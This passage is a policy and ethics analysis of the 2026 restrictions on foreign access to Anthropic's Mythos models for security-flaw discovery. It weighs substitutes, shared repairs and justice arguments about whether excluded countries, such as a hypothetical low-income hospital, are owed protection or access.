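The export order of 12 June targeted foreigners, but Americans lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 too. The difference between countries appeared only when access returned. Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, while foreign partners had to wait at least until the controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic confirmed on 14 July that it had begun to restore foreign partners' access, so the first of them waited between 18 and 32 days.

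Some foreigners supported the restriction. Koopman (2026), in *Darktrace*, reports that the British security company Darktrace thought it was about safety, not about shutting Britain out. That is a fair reading of Anthropic's decision to switch the models off for everybody, but it fits less well with the government's order, which distinguished people by nationality, or with the American-only list of 26 June.

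Businesses abroad learned from the episode that they could lose access to an American tool in an afternoon. The law firm HSF Kramer advised companies to review their supplier contracts and plan for losing models they depend on. It also warned multinationals that staff in the United States might not be allowed to share such a tool with foreign colleagues. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. This would allow it to obey a similar order in the future by cutting off only foreigners, which would give Americans less reason to object.

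### Whether allies' testers may see the models

The June order barred foreign government testers as well as foreign customers. Chatham House argues that shutting out other countries' safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis, such as a financial crash involving AI. AISI tested Mythos 5 in July, after the controls ended, so sharing a model with an ally was evidently possible again.

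Conner's list of open questions includes whether the August framework allows it. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, so Britain lost early access to a leading model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. This doesn't show that an American rule prevented the test, since AISI tests only by agreement.

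### Depending on other people's repairs

A flaw in Linux exists on every machine that runs the affected version, in any country. When a Glasswing partner finds the flaw and the maintainers repair it, a Kenyan bank can install the repair without using Mythos. This is the best argument that a restricted release can help the countries it leaves out.

But they get that help late, because Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until a repair is available. Suppose a partner finds a flaw on day 0 and the maintainers publish a repair on day 14, the early average for serious flaws. The partner can protect itself from day 0, for instance by disconnecting the affected service. A bank without access hears about the flaw on day 14. If it takes 30 days to install updates, it stays exposed until day 44. During those 30 days, attackers can study the published repair too.

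With early access, this bank could have protected itself during the first 14 days, when few people knew of the flaw. Learning to install updates in seven days would instead remove 23 days of exposure after the flaw became public. Faster installation would probably help the bank more, unless attackers already had a model good enough to find the flaw themselves. It would also require staff, but no permission from Anthropic or the US government.

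The number of repairs makes this harder. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. If 1 per cent of those were in software that a bank uses, the bank would have to install repairs for about 330 serious flaws over roughly six months, or almost two a day. Software companies combine many repairs into one update, which reduces the work. However, Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times as high, because its figures come from a survey of only some partners.

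A country without access can't rely on repairs made elsewhere to cover software that only it uses. Nobody in Glasswing has a reason to scan a tax system that one ministry commissioned from a local company, or a payment app used in a single country. The Indian payment companies wanted Mythos for this kind of software. If a country has no access, attackers who get a strong model will be the first to examine such code closely.

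Some foreign regulators lobbied for advance briefings on what Anthropic had found if they could not have the model itself. Most countries got only public announcements. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cyber-emergency team, summarised one announcement four days after Anthropic published it. Thai companies can learn from such a notice that the programme exists, but they get no advance warning of particular flaws.

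In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers find and repair flaws. Everyone who installs those repairs benefits, including people in countries where no organisation has Mythos. But other shared services could shrink. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the American agency whose public warnings defenders in many countries use.

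### What could replace access

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, provided the quickest substitute for Mythos. By 1 June it had given GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine British financial institutions, according to *The Cybersecurity AI Challenge Facing UK Banks and the Role of OpenAI* (Miller, 2026). GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at hacking, so these institutions probably lost little by using it. But a second American supplier doesn't protect a bank from US government restrictions. Less than a month later, the government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model.

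Since August, Mythos itself has also been available indirectly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that Claude Security, a product for business customers, now uses Mythos 5 to scan their code. Customers get the results of the scan but cannot direct the model freely. For a company that mainly wants to find flaws in its own programs, this could replace much of what direct access offers, if Anthropic sells the product in the company's country.

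**National models and computing.** Rees wants Britain to build its own models and infrastructure, and warned that "we don't have two years". But in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so a national model started that summer would probably arrive after attackers had an equivalent, and might still be worse than the American ones. Unlike most countries, Britain has the researchers and money to try. National computing power is more useful in the short term, because a country can run someone else's open-weight model on it.

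Once a bank has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, no foreign government can switch it off. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, which would put one level with Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027. AISI estimates a lag of four to five months on narrow hacking tasks, which would mean August or September. By either estimate, defenders in excluded countries could soon have a model roughly as good as the one Glasswing's members had in April, although those members have since moved on to better models.

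For some tasks, much weaker models may be enough. The AIEONME Foundation cites tests by the security company AISLE in which all eight small open-weight models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. One had just 3.6 billion parameters. But AISLE started from flaws that Mythos had already found, and recognising a known flaw is easier than searching millions of lines of code for an unknown one.

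Open-weight models also give defenders no head start, since attackers can download them on the same day. A Glasswing member could search its code before most attackers had a comparable tool, but a bank that waits for an open-weight model has to find and fix the flaws in its software while attackers are looking for them too.

The future supply of Chinese models is also uncertain. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Existing copies would keep working, but they would fall further behind newer models each month. A country that switched from American to Chinese models to escape political risk could end up depending on the Chinese government's decisions instead of the American government's.

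Countries in a region could share the cost of a model, the computers to run it and the people to check its findings. The model is the cheapest of these: at Mythos 5.2's prices, a scan that reads ten million tokens of code and writes one million costs $120, which even a small central bank can afford. Skilled people are scarcer, so a shared team that scanned software for hospitals and banks in ten countries could do more good than ten separate subscriptions. The closest example so far is ENISA's access, because the agency can pass on what it learns to 27 governments.

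A group of countries could also bargain for better terms, such as notice before a company withdraws a model, but an American export order would override any contract. For everyday uses, price may matter more than politics. Zenobia Chan argues in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that the region's users need affordable models that work in local languages and can be replaced without serious disruption. She expects governments there to combine American and Chinese technology. This can keep a ministry's chatbot running, but it doesn't give a bank the strongest tool for finding security flaws before criminals do.

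**Negotiated access.** A country can get the frontier model itself only by agreement with the developer and, in practice, with Washington. Japan, India and the EU received offers of access within two months of Anthropic's first announcement, faster than any of them could have built a comparable model. In June the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might have made such access more regular. Chatham House expects a scheme limited to certain countries to increase fears of a security gap elsewhere.

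The EU's experience shows that an offer of access guarantees little. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the standards for access as fragmented and set ad hoc by the companies, and the US government can overrule the companies. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an Indian policy newsletter, therefore treats American control over early access as a question of sovereignty for other countries. An ally could ask for a published standard, a minimum notice period and continued access for its testers during a dispute. None of the offers reported in 2026 included those terms.

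## Is unequal access across countries unjust?

A hospital in a low-income country might keep its patient records in a program that a local company wrote for a dozen hospitals, with a flaw that would let an intruder lock every record and demand payment. A restricted model such as Claude Mythos 5.2 could find this flaw when the hospital's only technician could not, but no low-income country was among those named as having access to Mythos in 2026.

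Someone who wanted to help could do it in three ways:

- Give the hospital the model, so that its own staff can look for flaws.
- Give it a repair service, in which a vetted team uses the model to check the hospital's software regularly and fixes what it finds.
- Give it only the repair, meaning a free fix for any flaw that somebody else happens to find.

The last of these may not help here at all, because nobody abroad has a reason to scan a program that only a dozen hospitals use. There are several moral arguments that somebody owes the hospital more than this, though they differ on who and how much.

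### A say for people exposed to the risk

People normally vote where they live. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, thinks this once made sense because neighbours affected one another more often, more deeply, in more ways and with more certainty than distant people did. Governments now regularly affect people far away, so he thinks the same reasons favour giving some of those people a vote. Applied to restricted models, the argument runs:

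1. Everyone significantly affected by a state's policy should have a say in making it.
2. US policy on who may use a strong hacking model significantly affects people abroad, including the hospital's patients.
3. Those people should therefore have a say in that policy.

The first premise is too broad. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that such arguments don't specify what is wrong with being affected. A new bakery may ruin the one across the street, but the old baker gets no vote on whether it opens. The premise is more plausible if it covers only serious harms that people cannot easily avoid. It would still cover the hospital's patients, but not a local design studio that merely wants a better model.

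It is also unclear how much say each person should have. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. Goodin prefers giving each person one vote, but thinks this is fair only if a body decides enough different matters for people's stakes to even out. A board that only allocated access to AI models would not meet that condition. Weighting the votes would also be difficult, because people would exaggerate their stakes.

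Goodin proposes a limited, elected tier of government above the state, which nobody is likely to build in time to help. A smaller step would be to consult foreign hospitals about the criteria for access and let them contest a refusal. Even a full vote would not guarantee the hospital access, since it could be outvoted. Goodin also leaves open which matters people should settle by voting, so someone could accept his principle and still want security experts to decide who gets a hacking tool.

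### Protection from a danger that others created

The second argument concerns responsibility for the danger:

1. Anyone who creates a foreseeable danger to others owes them reasonable protection from it.
2. Developers of strong hacking models create such a danger for the hospital.
3. Those developers therefore owe the hospital reasonable protection.

The first premise resembles a test in negligence law. Goodin notes that English and Australian courts have asked whether someone's actions affected another person so directly that the person acting should have foreseen it. The second premise is harder to establish. As long as only trustworthy defenders use a model, it may make the hospital safer. The danger comes from unauthorised users, from published patches that show attackers where the flaws are, and from public versions whose safeguards someone can bypass.

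A developer's duty therefore grows when it releases a model widely. A company that sells a safeguarded version to everyone but keeps the unrestricted version for a few adds some risk for the hospital while withholding the best defence against it.

Developers also share responsibility. If an attacker uses one company's model, the others can say they did no harm, but all the developers could pay into a common fund without first working out whose model caused which attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spread of such models raises the hospital's chance of a crippling attack from 2 to 5 per cent a year, and that an attack would cost it $200,000. The developers would together have added $6,000 a year to its expected losses. A large scan costs about $120 at Mythos 5.2's prices, so even with a week of a specialist's time, protecting the hospital might cost less than those added losses.

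The developer has a duty to protect the hospital, but it can choose how and doesn't have to give the hospital access to the model. Similarly, a factory that pollutes a well owes its neighbours clean water but doesn't have to let them into its laboratory.

### Fair shares across borders

The third argument doesn't depend on anyone having endangered the hospital. It starts from John Rawls, the American philosopher who argued in 1971 that economic inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. Rawls applied this rule, the difference principle, only inside a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) describes how Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge extended it to the world:

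1. When people share institutions that distribute benefits, inequalities between them are just only if they benefit the worst off.
2. International trade and its rules are institutions of this kind.
3. Nationality is an accident of birth, like race or social class, so it can't justify an exception.
4. Global institutions are therefore just only if no feasible alternative would do more for the world's worst-off people.

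Another philosopher, Brian Barry, disputed the second premise. He thought people could trade freely for centuries without becoming part of a single cooperative enterprise. AI probably involves closer ties than the ancient trade in pottery and spices that he had in mind. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that AI's value may depend on workers, users, data, public research and natural resources in many countries. But on this argument a country's claim depends on its contribution, and the poorest countries may have contributed little.

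Thomas Nagel (2005) rejects the argument at a deeper level in *The Problem of Global Justice*. He holds that people owe one another economic justice only if they live under the same sovereign power, which coerces them and acts in their name. Outside the state, he recognises humanitarian duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that these duties end once everyone's basic needs are met, no matter how much more other people have.

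Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reply that international bodies coerce people too. A country can't realistically leave the World Trade Organization, so its citizens have to live with the organisation's rules. The US export order of June 2026 gives their reply some support, because people around the world lost access to Claude Fable 5 and could not opt out. Nagel could answer that the US government did not claim to issue the order in foreigners' name. But this has the awkward result that a government could owe foreigners less by denying that it must justify itself to them.

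Both sides of the dispute, even Nagel's, support helping the hospital, because medical care is a basic need. They would disagree about the design studio, which has no humanitarian claim but might have a claim under the global difference principle.

That principle doesn't require equal access either. A restricted release could satisfy it if giving some defenders the model first left the worst-off people safer than any feasible alternative. A supporter of Project Glasswing could make this argument, but would also have to show that adding a repair service for poor hospitals would not make those people safer still.

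Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, combine several arguments of this kind and conclude that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who contributed nothing to them. They contrast two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt free of charge from 1959. The contrast shows how much harm secrecy can do, but unlike a hacking model, neither invention becomes more dangerous as more people get it.

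Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights fits the hospital better. It is strongest when a technology is the only or best feasible way to secure a right, and it loses its force once people's basic needs are met. They concede that most current uses of AI may not pass the stricter test. Finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's records program could be an exception, if nobody can find it in time without such a model.

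### Reasons to keep access narrow

Each new user adds an account that someone could steal or misuse. This is a good reason to limit the number of users, but it has little bearing on which countries they should be in. Another American company adds about as much risk as a first hospital in Malawi if both are equally secure. A poor hospital is probably less secure, though, which is a reason to prefer the repair service. One vetted team could check a hundred hospitals while adding only one organisation to the list of users.

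A short delay may also protect the people it excludes, if defenders repair widely used software before attackers get an equally capable model. The Stimson Center opposes long-term restrictions but accepts that a temporary one may have been right for Mythos. It expects restrictions to work only in the short term, and worries that they will divert money from patching and other defences. The delay does nothing for the hospital's local program unless someone uses the time to check it. Officials who defend a delay as good for everyone should therefore ensure that some repairs cover software used only in excluded countries.

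Governments also have special duties to their own citizens. Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020), mostly philosophers writing about COVID-19 vaccines, accept for the sake of argument that these duties justify giving citizens some priority, but deny that they justify absolute priority. In their view, a country may keep at most enough vaccine to stop each infected person from infecting more than one other on average, and should release any further doses that could prevent substantial harm elsewhere.

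There is no equally clear number for AI, but the case for putting citizens first is weaker in one respect than it is for vaccines. A vaccine dose sent to Peru is no longer available in Texas, whereas scanning a foreign hospital's systems takes only some computing power and specialists' time away from an American hospital. A government may still worry that a foreign user will leak the model or use it against its citizens. That risk justifies stricter checks and sometimes a refusal of access, but not denying a foreign hospital a repair.

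Finally, a government could make access equal by taking the model away from everyone. The June shutdown did this for Anthropic's customers, and it made no excluded hospital safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, a strong objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The three arguments above don't rely on valuing equality in that way, since they are arguments for a say, for protection or for the best feasible outcome for the worst off. Denying everyone a dangerous tool can also help people if it keeps the tool from attackers who have no good substitute.

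### What the hospital can claim

The arguments support different kinds of help:

| Argument | What it supports for the hospital | When it would support giving the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk should have a say | A hearing, and reasons for any refusal | If a fair process chose to |
| Those who create a danger owe protection | A repair service for as long as the danger lasts | If no service could protect the hospital |
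| Nagel's humanitarian duties | Enough help to keep basic care running, perhaps only the repair | If basic care depended on it |
| The global difference principle | Whatever does most for the worst off, probably a service | If direct use did more good than a service, even after counting misuse |
| Everyone should benefit from advanced technology | A real benefit, such as a repair or a service | If only direct use brought the benefit |

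None of them gives the hospital a strong claim to the model itself. Its technician might not be able to tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and someone would still have to fix any real flaw. The company that wrote the records program has a better claim, because it could repair the program for all twelve hospitals. But most of Anthropic's partners were organisations where it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a company that serves a dozen hospitals probably wouldn't qualify.

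Restricting a model like Mythos is therefore not unjust in itself. A restriction is much harder to defend if it leaves the hospital with nobody to look for the flaw when a service could look for it cheaply and with little added risk.

### Two precedents

Governments have had to allocate dangerous or scarce things before, such as nuclear technology and vaccines, but each differs from AI in important ways.

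| | Nuclear material | Vaccine dose | Restricted model | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one person's use leave less for others? | Yes | Yes | Only some computing power and staff time | No |
| Could the recipient use it to attack someone? | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely, though attackers can study it |
| Can the supplier take it back? | Sometimes | No | Yes, if the supplier hosts it | No |

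Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises help with it. The five recognised nuclear powers also agree to negotiate towards disarmament.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar exchange for AI. States that joined a safety treaty could receive AI resources and technology, which might attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI. Under one proposal it reviews, certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. That could put more pressure on a poor country to join, but it could also cut the hospital off from those products if its government had not met the conditions.

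Giving help in return for restraint can also work for AI, and hosting makes it easier because a supplier can stop serving a country that breaks its promises. Inspection is harder for AI than for nuclear technology, since inspectors can weigh uranium and visit an enrichment plant, but a copied set of model weights fits on a few disks. Most poor countries also have little restraint to offer, because they could not build a frontier model anyway. They could offer other things, such as prosecuting criminals who misuse models from their territory and reporting attacks quickly.

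The treaty set no deadline for disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five nuclear powers it recognised still have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that promised wider access "in time" could make a temporary privilege permanent in the same way.

COVAX was an international scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines and distribute them fairly among more than 190 participants. Gavi, the World Health Organization and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations led it. *Voluntariness or legal obligation?* describes how rich countries offered vaccines to all their citizens while the least developed countries could not guarantee enough even for priority groups such as health workers. Broad promises of fair access evidently did not overcome differences in wealth and supply.

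The WHO had proposed giving each country doses in proportion to its population until it had vaccinated 20 per cent of its people. Emanuel and colleagues objected that countries with equal populations can have very different needs. Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, has three phases. The first sends doses where each one would prevent the most years of life lost to early death. The second also counts poverty and lost national income, and the third gives priority to countries where the virus is spreading fastest.

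*Combatting Covid-19* calls the model unethically selective because it treats preventing early deaths as especially urgent. This objection is serious for anyone who thinks every life has an equal claim to be saved. The paper also objects that the model barely addresses allocation between countries. That is less convincing, because each phase of the model has a measure for ranking countries.

For AI, the scarce resource to allocate this way would be skilled people's time. Suppose a repair team has time for one more client. A large city hospital serves a million people and has its own security staff, so the team's help would only cut its yearly chance of a shutdown from 2 to 1.5 per cent. The rural hospital serves 200,000 people, and the team's help would cut its chance from 6 to 2 per cent. Helping the rural hospital would spare an average of 8,000 people a year from losing their hospital's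 services, compared with 5,000 for the city hospital, even though allocating by population would favour the city. Once the team has written a repair, it doesn't have to choose who gets it, because every hospital that runs the same program can have a copy.

Emanuel and colleagues also think it can be reasonable to withhold vaccines from a country that cannot administer them, though others may then have to help it build that capacity. They think withholding vaccines because a government is unjust is rarely appropriate, since the people who suffer often had little say in what it did. This reasoning applies well to repairs too. The hospital's patients should not go unprotected because their government is authoritarian or neglected cybersecurity. But such a government could use the model itself to break into journalists' phones, so a supplier may refuse it the model while still providing repairs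 to the country's hospitals.

Under the Fair Priority Model, all countries also move to the next phase at roughly the same time, based on worldwide harm. A developer restricting access to an AI model could apply this idea by counting unrepaired software in excluded countries, as well as at its partners, when deciding whether defenders are ready.

### Sharing profits

Donations from AI companies could pay for repair teams. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that these companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative advances in AI. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to reducing harm from the AI that produced the profits, so protecting hospitals would be a suitable use.

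A company will more readily make such a promise before it knows whether it will have to pay. But the hospital may suffer an attack years before any company earns a windfall, and a company that spends all its income on new data centres might never report a windfall. A smaller payment for each restricted release would arrive sooner.

Governments could also tax AI use, as *Position* (2026) proposes. The paper warns that rich countries will benefit most from existing taxes because they host the companies and the chips. Taxing use would let other countries collect something too, but the poorest would collect little if each country kept only what its own users paid. If people in the hospital's country spent $2 million a year on AI, a 3 per cent tax would raise $60,000, which might pay for one or two specialists. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* mentions the option of internationally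 governed funds, which could direct money to where the need is greatest. It adds that the communities supplying labour, data or resources need representation, because money can be collected efficiently and still be distributed unfairly.

### Reserved access

Developers could instead reserve some places in restricted programmes for public-interest users abroad. Trump's June order does something similar at home by directing officials to help rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools. Reserving one in ten of Glasswing's roughly 200 places for organisations serving low-income countries would have provided about 20. Giving those places to regional repair teams or companies that maintain medical software could have protected many more people than giving them to individual hospitals.

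*Voice and Access in AI*, a paper on countries outside the AI frontier, considers both structured access to deployed models and building national ones. The barriers it identifies include limited computing infrastructure and the uneven distribution of skilled people, and a reserved place removes neither. The developer would also have to fund staff. A reserved place is still a favour that the developer or the US government can withdraw, unless its terms prevent this.

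### Openness and independence

Open-weight models would reduce that dependence. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence and to giving users more control over AI. A regional repair team with its own copy of a model could have kept working through the June shutdown.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that few organisations can provide the computing power, further training and oversight that open models need, and that public institutions should supply them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns Europe against swapping American suppliers for Chinese ones. A poor country would find such a swap even harder to avoid.

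People also disagree about how much safety is lost when models are released openly. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", because nobody can monitor or withdraw a published model. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* questions how much the power to withdraw a model achieves. After the reported leak of Mythos Preview, that power at least gave Anthropic a way to shut the intruders out. As a compromise, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers openly release more capable models only after showing that doing so is safe. For the models that are best at hacking, that would probably mean a delay, during which the hospital would still need a repair service.

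### A voice as well as use

Access to a model differs from influence over it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of democratising AI: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about it. These goals can conflict; for example, people with a say in the decisions might vote to restrict use. Seger and colleagues give shared decision-making the main role because someone has to settle such conflicts.

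The foreign partners that lost Mythos 5 in June had been able to use the model but had no say in decisions about access. A country could also have a say but no access, for instance if its health ministry helped set the criteria for restricted access but none of its hospitals qualified. Having a say would still be worth something, because the ministry could object to a rule that limits access to organisations whose failure would affect 100 million people. It could also ask for notice before a shutdown and for someone to review refusals.

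A company could start with a small advisory board that includes hospitals and cyber-emergency teams from excluded countries. Members would need enough information to judge the company's decisions, and the company would have to explain publicly why it rejected their advice. The board would take time to change anything, so the company should not offer the hospital's country a seat on it instead of a repair service.
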